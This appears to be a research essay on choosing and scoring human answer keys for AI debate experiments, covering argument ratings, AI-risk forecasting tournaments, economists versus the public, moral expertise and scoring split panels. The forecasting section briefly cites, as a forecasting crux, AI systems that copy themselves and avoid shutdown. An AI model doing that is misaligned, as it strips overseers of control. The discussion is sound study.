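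The most useful result for the thesis is that raters of one critique largely agreed about the critique's strength despite holding opposite views about the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments greatly reduces subjectivity without eliminating it. But the raters did not also rate conclusions under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show how much more they would have disagreed about those. The raters were also a small group of collaborators and acquaintances who used the same detailed rubric, and the researchers accept that different raters might have produced different results.

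The rest of the dataset had less scrutiny. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most have no second rating, so using the dataset as an answer key mostly means using one careful person's opinion. Where there is a second rater, that person's ratings are closer to Cooper's first ratings than the best model's are. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from hers by 0.139 on average, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

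### Scoring a debate by its arguments

If the thesis is right, a panel could rate the arguments in a debate without answering the question itself. The rubric offers a way to use those ratings to test the judge. Raters score a critique's centrality (how much the text depends on the claims under attack) and strength (how far it refutes those claims). Multiplying the two gives the share of the text's case that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone fully convinced by the text should be about 75% convinced after reading the critique.

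Suppose a judge is certain that a city should make its buses free, and then hears an objection about cost that the panel scores at 0.25. By the panel's score, the judge's confidence should fall to about 75%. A judge who drops to 30% has given the objection too much weight, and one who stays at 100% has ignored it. Researchers can calculate these errors without knowing whether the buses should be free.

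A debater judged against a specialist panel can win by reporting what experts think. The rubric also addresses this problem by giving an appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this theory", no credit for strength unless the critique adds its own argument.

Debates may suit this kind of rating better than isolated critiques. Cooper and colleagues found that raters struggled when they did not know what background to assume. For example, raters assessed a critique of the claim that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique was that choosing the embryo harms nobody who would otherwise have existed. This seems strong at first, but philosophers have well-known objections to the view behind it, and raters disagreed about whether to count them. In a debate, the other side can raise those objections, and the panel can rate the exchange as it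 stands.

Researchers still can't tell from ratings of arguments which debater should win. A debater can argue well for a wrong answer, and both debaters can overlook the most important consideration. Sometimes the question depends entirely on one disputed belief, such as whether God exists, and a rater has to take a side on it to judge whether the argument succeeds. Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. Their only evidence is that people normally reach conclusions on philosophical topics by considering arguments. A judge who weighs every argument as the panel would is therefore a good judge of arguments, but researchers need Cooper and colleagues' assumption to call its verdicts right.

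### Long arguments about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has twice tested whether long discussion leads opposing groups to agree. The first test was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, who had strong records on short-range questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about events too far off to check, the organisers could instead score people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

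The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

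Critics of the tournament suggested that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that the best advocates were missing. The institute therefore ran a smaller adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

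The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants were paid by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and could attend three question sessions with experts. Everyone argued on an online forum, and once a fortnight each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also considered about 250 ideas in a search for "cruxes", events whose outcomes would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts.

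| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. A reflection group that meets for two months therefore needs a control group as much as a deliberative poll does.

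Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The groups also differed little about the near future. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Their method allows sceptics only small expected changes, because the average of a consistent forecaster's possible later forecasts, weighted by probability, has to equal the current forecast. In one illustration, a sceptic's forecast of 1% would rise to 3.4% if the event happened, which had a one-in-five probability, and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

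The two groups started from different assumptions about the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they were more willing to follow an argument through several steps. The objection about starting points would predict this difference. It also partly fits Cooper and colleagues' thesis, since the groups understood the same arguments but drew different conclusions.

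The two groups were much closer on a broad set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This panel might therefore provide a usable answer key for a debate about whether AI will eventually do severe harm, but it would not provide one for a debate about catastrophe by 2100.

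The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so this was a hard test, and an ordinary panel would probably have begun closer together. The selection also shows how easily an organiser could set the answer key by choosing the panel. At the end of the project, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 people was 2.2%, halfway between them. If the organisers had invited twice as many people from one side, the median would have depended much more on that side's typical members.

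### What later events have shown

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, specialists had given the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, and superforecasters 7% to 20%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, specialists more so. Specialists had expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

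Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuing trend. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

These results don't settle who was right about the long run. Participants who were more accurate on short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about AI than the rest. Those who underestimated AI progress may need to reconsider their forecasts, but predicting how well AI systems do on tests is a different task from predicting whether they will destroy civilisation. Like the evidence on Tetlock's political experts, these results are a reason not to choose panel members for long-range questions by their short-range records.

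Later forecasts have missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over 18 months, and that AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

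### What it means when a group converges

The Olympiad forecasts show why agreement within a group is weak evidence that it is right. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the gold medal in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030. If the two groups had talked until they agreed on 2032, an observer might have seen the compromise as progress, but any date between their forecasts would have been at least four years too late.

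Researchers therefore need to know why people changed their answers. In the rating test, a rater who had misread a critique could reread it and see the mistake, and so could anyone else. Correcting such mistakes improves the answer key. If group members settle on a middle answer as a compromise, or come to share an intuition after hearing it often, the key looks more certain without being more accurate. An organiser should ask for a written reason with every change, as both projects did in some form, and could have outsiders sort the reasons into corrected errors, new facts and everything else.

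A failure to converge is also hard to interpret. It might suggest that a moral question has no single answer, but people also fail to converge on questions of fact, as the participants did on the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Many scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations find it difficult to say whether they changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such scholars and found that about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is progress that a yes-or-no answer key cannot record.

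The best way to test an extended-reflection group would be to compare it with a second group that starts with different opinions, reads the same material in a different order, and has no contact with the first until the end. If both groups reached the same answer, it would be less likely that their initial opinions or the reading order had determined it, although both could still share an error common in their society. If each group agreed internally but the two groups reached different answers, a researcher who had run only one would have mistaken an accident of recruitment for the result of reflection. Neither project ran separate groups in this way.

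### The cost of each question

Rating an argument takes relatively little time. Cooper and colleagues report that rating a critique of a short text takes about 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the 274 first ratings in their test would have taken 23 to 69 hours. The meetings took another 28 to 48 person-hours if four to six people attended. Together, that is between one and just over two hours of work per critique, not counting written discussion and second checks. A debate with six separate arguments would need about 6 to 13 person-hours from a panel.

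Reaching a considered answer to a large question takes far longer. If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration spent a total of about 1,200 hours, mostly on one question and its cruxes. They finished without agreeing on an answer. At that rate, 20 questions would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. With 20 questions, a score near 70% would still vary by about 10 points in either direction by chance, so only large differences between debate procedures would be detectable.

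Forecasting questions have become much cheaper to answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Researchers can check the AI systems' record on those questions because the answers become known. They can't do this for questions of value, and an AI panel might share errors with an AI judge. A more promising way to save money is to have an extended-reflection group answer a small random sample of the questions and compare its answers with a cheaper human panel's. If the two rarely differ, researchers could use the cheaper panel for the rest.

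## Which panel should count when panels conflict

If specialists, citizens and a reflection group disagree about a policy, a researcher has to decide whose answer to use when scoring the debate's verdict. That choice depends on why each group's answer should count.

### Three grounds of authority

Each panel has authority for a different reason. Specialists know more, the citizens in a deliberative poll represent the people who will live with the decision, and members of an extended-reflection group have thought about the question for longer.

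*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) separates two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. Passengers accept a pilot's decision because the pilot is probably right. Voters who backed the losing candidate accept an election result because the procedure was fair, even if they still think the majority chose badly. A panel's knowledge and long reflection are reasons to think its answer is correct, whereas its representativeness is a reason to accept the answer even if it is wrong.

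A score therefore means different things with different panels. Agreement with good specialists is evidence that the verdicts are correct, and agreement with a deliberative poll is evidence that an informed public would accept them. Agreement with the poll could also be evidence of correctness, since participants learn and discuss, but it would be weaker evidence because a weekend gives them less knowledge and reflection than the other panels have.

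Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) argue that philosophers debating moral expertise have confused expertise with authority. An engineer may know better than anyone how closing a street would affect traffic but have no right to decide whether to close it. A representative poll has limits too, because nobody elected its participants. Schuster and Kilov, writing about AI systems trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, argue that public input alone does not make a system's decisions legitimate.

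### Economists and the public

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared economists' and the public's answers to 19 policy questions. A panel of 41 senior economists at elite American universities had already answered the questions, and Sapienza and Zingales put simplified versions to representative samples of about 1,000 American households. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average.

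| Statement (shortened) | Economists who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| A fuel tax cuts carbon dioxide emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules significantly help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) left Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92% | 46% |
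| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 53% | 43% |
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 51% | 56% |

These figures partly reflect how sure people were, because an economist who answered "uncertain" counts as not agreeing. For example, 67% of the public and 39% of the economists agreed that chief executives are overpaid, but only 9% of the economists disagreed. An answer key has only one correct side per question, so a more useful comparison leaves out the "uncertain" answers and takes the more popular side in each group. By that count, the two groups gave opposite answers to 7 of the 19 questions, so a judge who matched the economists every time would score only 63% on a key based on the public's answers.

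Politics explains little of the gap between the economists and the public. The economists were more liberal and trusted markets more, but when Sapienza and Zingales compared them only with Democrats who trusted markets, the average difference was still 30 points.

The public might not have known what economists think. To test this, the researchers began three questions in separate surveys by telling people that nearly all economic experts agreed with the statement. Support for the claim about fuel taxes rose from 23% to 26%, which could be due to chance, and support for the claim about NAFTA rose from 46% to 51%. The third statement was that very few investors can consistently predict whether a stock will rise or fall on a given day. Every economist had endorsed it, but public agreement fell from 55% to 43% when people heard that experts agreed.

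This experiment suggests that researchers cannot remove a conflict between panels just by telling one what the other thinks. It doesn't show how the public would answer after a deliberative poll, because a single sentence announcing a consensus gives people no reasons and no chance to ask questions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the questions. A smaller comparison, the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, covered ten later statements and found an average difference of 25 percentage points among people with an opinion. Only 7% of economists thought banning large companies from charging excessive prices during a market shock would serve the economy well, compared with 80% of the public. But 92% of both groups agreed that policymakers who can't commit to a rule in advance often end up with poor policy. The public sample was only 100 people recruited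 online.

### Dividing up a congestion charge

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a city should charge drivers $10 to enter its centre on weekdays. The debate will involve forecasting, weighing interests and testing for consistency, and a different panel is best placed to judge each.

The forecast covers how much traffic would fall and how bus times, air quality and shop sales would change. Transport economists and engineers are a good choice to judge it, because cities such as London and Stockholm have charged drivers for years and specialists have been able to compare predictions with results.

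Bus passengers would get to work sooner, but a cleaner who has to drive in before the buses start would pay about $2,500 a year. No traffic model can show how many minutes of other people's time would justify that cost. Participants in a deliberative poll could weigh these interests, but the organisers would have to decide whom to sample. Only the city's residents elect its council, while many of the drivers who would pay live outside the city. A poll of the city and a poll of the region could produce opposite results, even though each represented its own population.

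A test of consistency looks for conflicts among people's beliefs. Someone might oppose the charge because they think a city should never ration public space by ability to pay, yet support parking meters, which do that. Finding such conflicts takes time and practice in argument, so an extended-reflection group or a panel of philosophers suits this test.

A conflict between two beliefs doesn't show which one to give up. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who decline to spend a similar sum on saving a child's life abroad. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) thinks these views conflict, but he concedes that a reader could resolve the conflict by deciding that it is acceptable to leave the child in the pond. A consistency panel can therefore rule out some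 combinations of answers but often cannot choose among the rest.

Researchers could combine specialists' forecasts with citizens' value judgments by asking citizens for the smallest fall in traffic that would justify a congestion charge. If the median citizen says 10% and the specialists expect 15%, the proxy answer key favours the charge. If new evidence lowers the forecast to 8%, the key switches to opposing the charge, and researchers don't need to poll citizens again. A forecast of 10.5% would be too close to the threshold to give a reliable answer.

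The idea behind this division is old. Singer recounts that Bertrand Russell thought people could investigate scientifically how to achieve a given end, but that recommending the end itself was closer to preaching. In a modern version, the public sets society's aims and experts advise on how to reach them. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) credits this version to the political philosopher Thomas Christiano.

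### Where facts and values mix

One objection is that real questions do not divide so neatly, and the economists' survey has several examples. The claim that a fuel tax is cheaper than car standards looks factual, but Sapienza and Zingales suspect that economists assumed the government would return the revenue fairly to taxpayers. They asked people who preferred car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to compensate. Only 17% said yes, and about half of the others said they did not trust the government to keep the promise. These people were making a political forecast, on which economists have no obvious advantage. The same doubt would arise if the city promised to spend the revenue from the congestion charge on buses.

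Some assumptions were written into the questions. In Sapienza and Zingales's online appendix, the economists' question about ending mortgage tax deductions included a compensating cut in tax rates. The public's version left this out, and the two groups' answers differed by 54 points.

Deciding what to forecast also involves values. A trade agreement can raise average income while most people lose, if a few gain a great deal. Economists routinely add up gains and losses, but some members of the public judged NAFTA by their own situation. Of the people who said it had made the average citizen worse off, 20% explained that they were worse off personally. In the congestion debate, specialists might forecast the average journey time, which would not help a citizen who wants to know what happens to people who work nights.

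The two questions on the stimulus show how a debater could exploit such differences. Nearly all the economists agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only about half agreed that it was worth the cost. Public agreement was nearly the same for both, so many people may have treated them as one question. A debater could cite the economists' answer on unemployment and lead the judge to think they had endorsed the whole policy.

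Even a factual answer can depend on values. Before specialists say "yes, shops will lose business", they must decide how sure they need to be, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Researchers can reduce these problems but not fully solve them. Citizens could first choose the outcomes they care about. Specialists would estimate the probability of each outcome and state their assumptions, including what they expect the council to do with the money. The citizens would then say whether they favour the charge if the forecasts are right. If they reject an assumption, a second group of specialists, perhaps people who study city budgets, could examine it.

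### Whether moral philosophers are experts

If some people are better than others at moral judgement, they might be able to answer the whole question, including the weighing of interests. Moral philosophers are the usual candidates. In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers denied having this ability. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so a philosopher can only analyse them. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong.

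Singer replied in 1972 that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. Mintz-Woo objects that needing more time isn't a mark of expertise, since an expert cook works faster than a beginner. But time can help people acquire expertise, which is enough to support giving a panel plenty of time.

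Schuster and Kilov raise a harder problem for Singer. Philosophers disagree even about basic moral principles, and no later result shows who was right, so a researcher has no reliable way to pick out the real experts.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, argues that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use, and that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want others to defer to them. Other philosophers hold that someone who accepts a moral claim purely on another person's word doesn't know it. This objection matters little for an answer key, because the researcher needs accurate answers and nobody has to adopt the panel's beliefs. The objection from democracy matters more, particularly if a government acts on the verdicts.

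Mintz-Woo offers a compromise by distinguishing two kinds of moral expert. A "strong" expert knows which moral position is correct and what follows from it. A "weak" expert knows the main positions and can work out what each implies, without knowing which is correct. Philosophers have a good claim to weak expertise, which the consistency part of the congestion question requires. People can then choose between positions with a better idea of what they are accepting.

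Experiments on philosophers' intuitions give little support to claims of strong expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read how many will be saved, and the gamble when they read how many will die, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The wording influenced philosophers as much as it did other academics. The effect was no smaller for those who claimed expertise on the issue, or for those who had to wait 15 seconds and consider other ways of describing the case.

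Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, while philosophers' answers did not change significantly. But a version of the disease problem clearly affected the philosophers, and across all five scenarios the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the laypeople's result in the shark scenario would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

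Philosophers may still be better than other people at evaluating arguments and evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students did this much better than comparison groups. Philosophers' written reasons could therefore be useful even where their votes deserve no extra weight.

### Philosophers, laypeople and language models

Recent comparisons have tested moral reasoning more directly, but their results depend on who judges the answers. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked professional philosophers, laypeople and six language models to analyse 12 new moral scenarios by identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and noting what else they needed to know. The 586 people who compared the answers rated the philosophers no better than the laypeople on any of these tasks.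 Three of the models, all since replaced by newer ones, did worse than the laypeople at identifying the relevant features.

This is weak evidence against philosophical training. The researchers compared only the best answer they could find from each human group for each scenario, so they could have missed a difference between typical members. The raters were also laypeople, who might not notice what a philosopher would count as a subtle mistake.

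*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) partly addresses the second problem by using three panels. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah and had GPT-4 write alternative replies in his style. Without knowing who had written which reply, laypeople found the AI's advice more useful in 59.6% of choices, ethics experts in 55.5% and business students in 51.3%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. The expert panel had just 11 members, including clergy and academics, and its result is compatible with experts preferring the AI's advice between about a third and three-quarters of the time. The three panels might agree, or the expert panel might be too small to reveal a disagreement.

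Philosophers can also write the criteria for marking an analysis, as they did for MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas. AI models' answers typically satisfied 60% to 75% of the criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked three leading models to write their own criteria, which covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also report that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those criteria, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points.

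So a low score can come from a faulty answer key. Zhu and Lazar's results are weaker evidence of good moral judgement, because even a very small model's list covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations. Listing what matters in the congestion debate is much easier than deciding how much each consideration should count.

The public may not accept philosophers as moral authorities. *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020) found that laypeople associate moral expertise with good character and concern for others, and consider formal training less important for it than for expertise in other fields.

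### Choosing the panel

At a minimum, researchers should fix the panel before running the debates. Otherwise they can choose whichever panel gives their method the higher score, even without meaning to. On the 19 questions in the economists' survey, a judge who guessed at random would score 50% on average against either group. If the researcher could pick the group after each verdict, the judge would match one of them on all 7 disputed questions and on about half of the other 12, for a score of 68%. Registering the panel in advance prevents this but doesn't make it the right panel, so researchers should also explain in the plan why that panel has authority over those questions.

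Another option is to report separate scores for several panels, much as Meincke and colleagues did with ratings of advice. If debate beats consultancy by a similar margin whether verdicts are scored against specialists, citizens or a reflection group, readers needn't decide which group matters most. If debate wins only when scored against specialists, readers can see that the result depends on trusting them. The scores should stay separate because, when two panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches exactly one of them. Averaging the two scores would then give every judge half a mark, so the question couldn't help to compare procedures.

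Using each panel only for the parts of a question it has authority on gives the clearest scores, because a researcher can tell whether the judge misread the traffic forecast or weighed people's interests differently from the public. It also takes the most work, because someone has to divide every question into parts. Whoever divides them could influence the result by classing a disputed assumption as a fact. Good scores on the parts also do not guarantee a good final verdict. A judge who is right 90% of the time on each of three parts, with independent errors, gets all three right only 73% of the time.

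Dividing a question like the congestion charge into parts is probably worth the extra work. The researchers could publish in advance how they divided the question and which panel counts for each part, then run a separate debate on each. They could also run a debate on the whole question and report how its verdict compares with each panel's overall answer. When a question can't easily be divided, such as whether a city owes more to its current residents than to future ones, it is more honest to report separate scores from several panels.

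## What to do when panel members disagree

Suppose a ten-member panel must decide whether to adopt the congestion charge now, run a six-month trial first, or reject it. Six choose adoption, three choose the trial and one chooses rejection. Two AI systems then debate the charge, one for and one against, and the judge may pick any of the three answers. Before scoring the judge's verdict, the researchers should find out why the panel split, because they can resolve only some kinds of disagreement.

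### Why panels split

A lone dissenting vote might be a mistake. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012) describes an exam at the University of Adelaide that used panels of 10 to 16 doctors as its answer key. Some doctors reported that they had clicked the wrong end of the scale and that the website did not let them correct it, so the researchers deleted any single outlying answer. That rule is risky on a contested question, because a lone dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. It is safer to ask every member to check their answers privately, as Emery Cooper did with her ratings of philosophical critiques.

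Members may also have understood the question differently. Someone who votes for a trial might think "adopt" means a charge that no later council could repeal. Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues (2005), in *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, asked 26 urologists to answer 115 questions and say which were confusing or irrelevant, then removed 18. Discussion is a good way to find an ambiguity, but members then need to vote again on a clearer question.

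A third cause is that members know different things. One question in Duggan and Charlin's study asked whether a scan for blood clots in the lung becomes more or less useful when a chest X-ray shows that parts of the lung have collapsed. The panel's answers fell into two opposing groups because some of the doctors did not know that the scan is less accurate in such patients. Discussion can remove this kind of disagreement if someone has the evidence and can show it to the others. If nobody has it, as with the number of shops that would close in this city, members can only compare guesses.

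Finally, members may agree on every forecast but disagree about whether faster buses justify charging a cleaner $2,500 a year. Discussion can help them identify this disagreement, and some may change their minds, but there is no factual mistake to correct. People can also still disagree on questions of fact after long discussion, as the forecasters who spent two months on AI risk did.

Researchers can often tell whether panel members disagree about evidence or values by asking each member for a written reason and a forecast. Suppose one of ten members rejects a congestion charge. If that member expects traffic to fall by 2% and everyone else expects 15%, the disagreement is at least partly about evidence. If all ten expect 15%, it is probably about values.

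### Six ways to mark one verdict

Suppose the members have checked their answers, agreed on the wording and shared their evidence, but are still split 6, 3 and 1. The table shows the score each possible verdict would get under six rules.

| Rule | Adopt | Trial | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior member decides (here, for the trial) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop the question | no mark | no mark | no mark |
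| Partial credit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Penalty against the whole distribution, if the judge is certain (lower is better) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| "Contested" is the right verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a panel of ten splits six to four, scoring by majority vote rewards the judge for siding with the six and hides the views of the other four. A typical panel member matches the majority on only 60% of such questions, so a judge who matches it equally often does as well as the panel's own members. The majority is also uncertain with so few people. If 60% of all qualified specialists favour adoption, a random panel of ten will give it five votes or fewer about 37% of the time.

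Forum AI has a senior expert settle disagreements between its labellers. This works well for slips and missing evidence, because that person can look things up. But on a question of values, it replaces ten opinions with one, and the answer key doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Seniority doesn't guarantee knowledge either. Duggan and Charlin thought that some of their experts were out of touch with areas outside their own interests, and that recent graduates would probably have had no trouble with the question about the lung scan.

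Test designers often drop questions that split their experts. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test for medical school applicants that kept a question only if at least 70% of the experts answered on the same side of the scale. The designers kept 412 questions and removed 176, or 30%. The congestion charge question would fail that rule. If such questions are dropped, judges are scored only where the panel finds the answer clear, and the score doesn't show how they do elsewhere.

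Partial credit gives some reward for any answer that at least one panel member chose. This makes sense when three specialists out of ten choose an answer, because that is substantial support, but it also raises the score a judge can get by guessing. A judge who picked one of the three answers at random would score 0.56 on average, compared with 0.33 under majority vote. Partial credit also hides how strong the consensus was, since the most popular answer gets full marks whether six members chose it or all ten did.

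The judge could instead give a probability for each answer, and the researchers could compare these with all ten votes. For example, they could count each member's chosen answer as 1 and the others as 0, add up the squared differences from the judge's probabilities, and average the totals over the members. A judge who is certain of adoption gets a penalty of 0 from six members and 2 from four, which averages 0.8. Giving each answer a third would lower the average to 0.67, and giving 60%, 30% and 10% would lower it to 0.54, the minimum possible. This rule uses all the information in the votes, but it rewards judges for predicting the panel. A judge who is sure that the charge is right, but knows that four specialists in ten disagree, has to report probabilities that reflect their disagreement to get the best score.

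Under the last rule, "contested" is the right verdict whenever no answer reaches a threshold such as 70%. Radharapu and colleagues similarly treated a tie as the correct outcome. The rule rewards a judge for noticing that informed people are divided, but it treats a 6–3–1 split the same as a 4–3–3 split, and the least popular answer as no worse than the most popular. A judge could also say "contested" every time, so the researchers need to include questions that are not contested. If the members disagree because some have missed the evidence, as with the lung scan, "contested" is the wrong answer.

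AI judges might rarely choose "contested" unless encouraged to. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 language models to predict the findings of published studies in economics and finance. On average, the models correctly predicted 78% of the positive effects and 64% of the negative ones, but only 35% of the mixed results and 19% of the cases with no significant effect. "Mixed" here mostly meant that the effect differed between groups or analyses, not that experts disagreed. A judge with the same preference for definite answers would still do badly under this rule.

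The best scoring rule depends on why panel members disagree. Majority vote is reasonable when members are estimating the same fact from similar evidence, because their errors may partly cancel. When they disagree about values, comparing the debate's verdict with the full distribution of their answers preserves more of what the panel said.

### The script concordance test

Medical educators have the most experience of marking people against a divided panel. Their script concordance test, which they have used for more than two decades, applies the partial-credit rule to doctors and medical students. (A "script" is the organised knowledge that lets an experienced doctor recognise a situation.)

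In one of Sibert and colleagues' questions, a 25-year-old man has fallen from his motorcycle and broken his pelvis. The candidate is considering a ruptured urethra and then learns that the urethra is bleeding. They rate how this affects the hypothesis from −2 (almost eliminates it) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (it can only be this).

Each panel member answers the same questions alone. To score an answer, the examiners divide the number of members who chose it by the number who chose the most popular answer. In Sibert and colleagues' example, six members out of ten choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 therefore gets 6/6, or 1 point, +2 gets 3/6, or 0.5, and 0 gets 1/6, or about 0.17. Answers that nobody on the panel chose get no points.

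The designers chose this rule because competent doctors reason differently about the same case, so an exam with one right answer would penalise good candidates. Some evidence suggests that the questions that split the panel are the useful ones. Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of clinical reasoning in the context of uncertainty*, gave a 102-question test in family medicine to 157 students, 30 residents and 30 practising doctors. On the questions that had divided the panel most, the difference between the least and most experienced groups had a large effect size of 1.5. On the questions with near-consensus, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. This shows that experienced doctors answer more like the panel, which is also made up of experienced doctors. They may be right, or they may have picked up the same habits.

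A variant of the test covers professional and ethical judgement. Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues (2023) studied a version about offering health care in both of Canada's official languages in *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test*. In one scenario, a physiotherapist treats a patient in French and gives her an exercise sheet in French. The patient then asks for an English copy so that her English-speaking husband can help. Candidates rate the physiotherapist's decision on a four-point scale with no midpoint, so they have to take a side.

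The 14 experts scored an average of 82% on their own answer key. When Deschênes and colleagues left each expert's own votes out of the key, the average fell to 76%, and the lowest score was 52%. On the congestion panel, for example, the ten members would average 0.77 with their own votes included and 0.70 without them, because the three who chose the trial would each have only two other members agreeing with them, and the one who chose rejection would have none. A debate judge has no vote in the key, so the fair comparison is with the averages that exclude the experts' own votes.

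### How large the panel should be

Duggan and Charlin cite a recommendation of at least ten panel members for reliable scores, and researchers advise about 15 for important exams. These recommendations apply to a candidate's total score over many questions, where chance differences between panels tend to average out. Ten members may be too few to show how opinion divides on a single question. If the true share choosing an answer is 60%, a ten-member panel's estimate of that share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a panel of 100.

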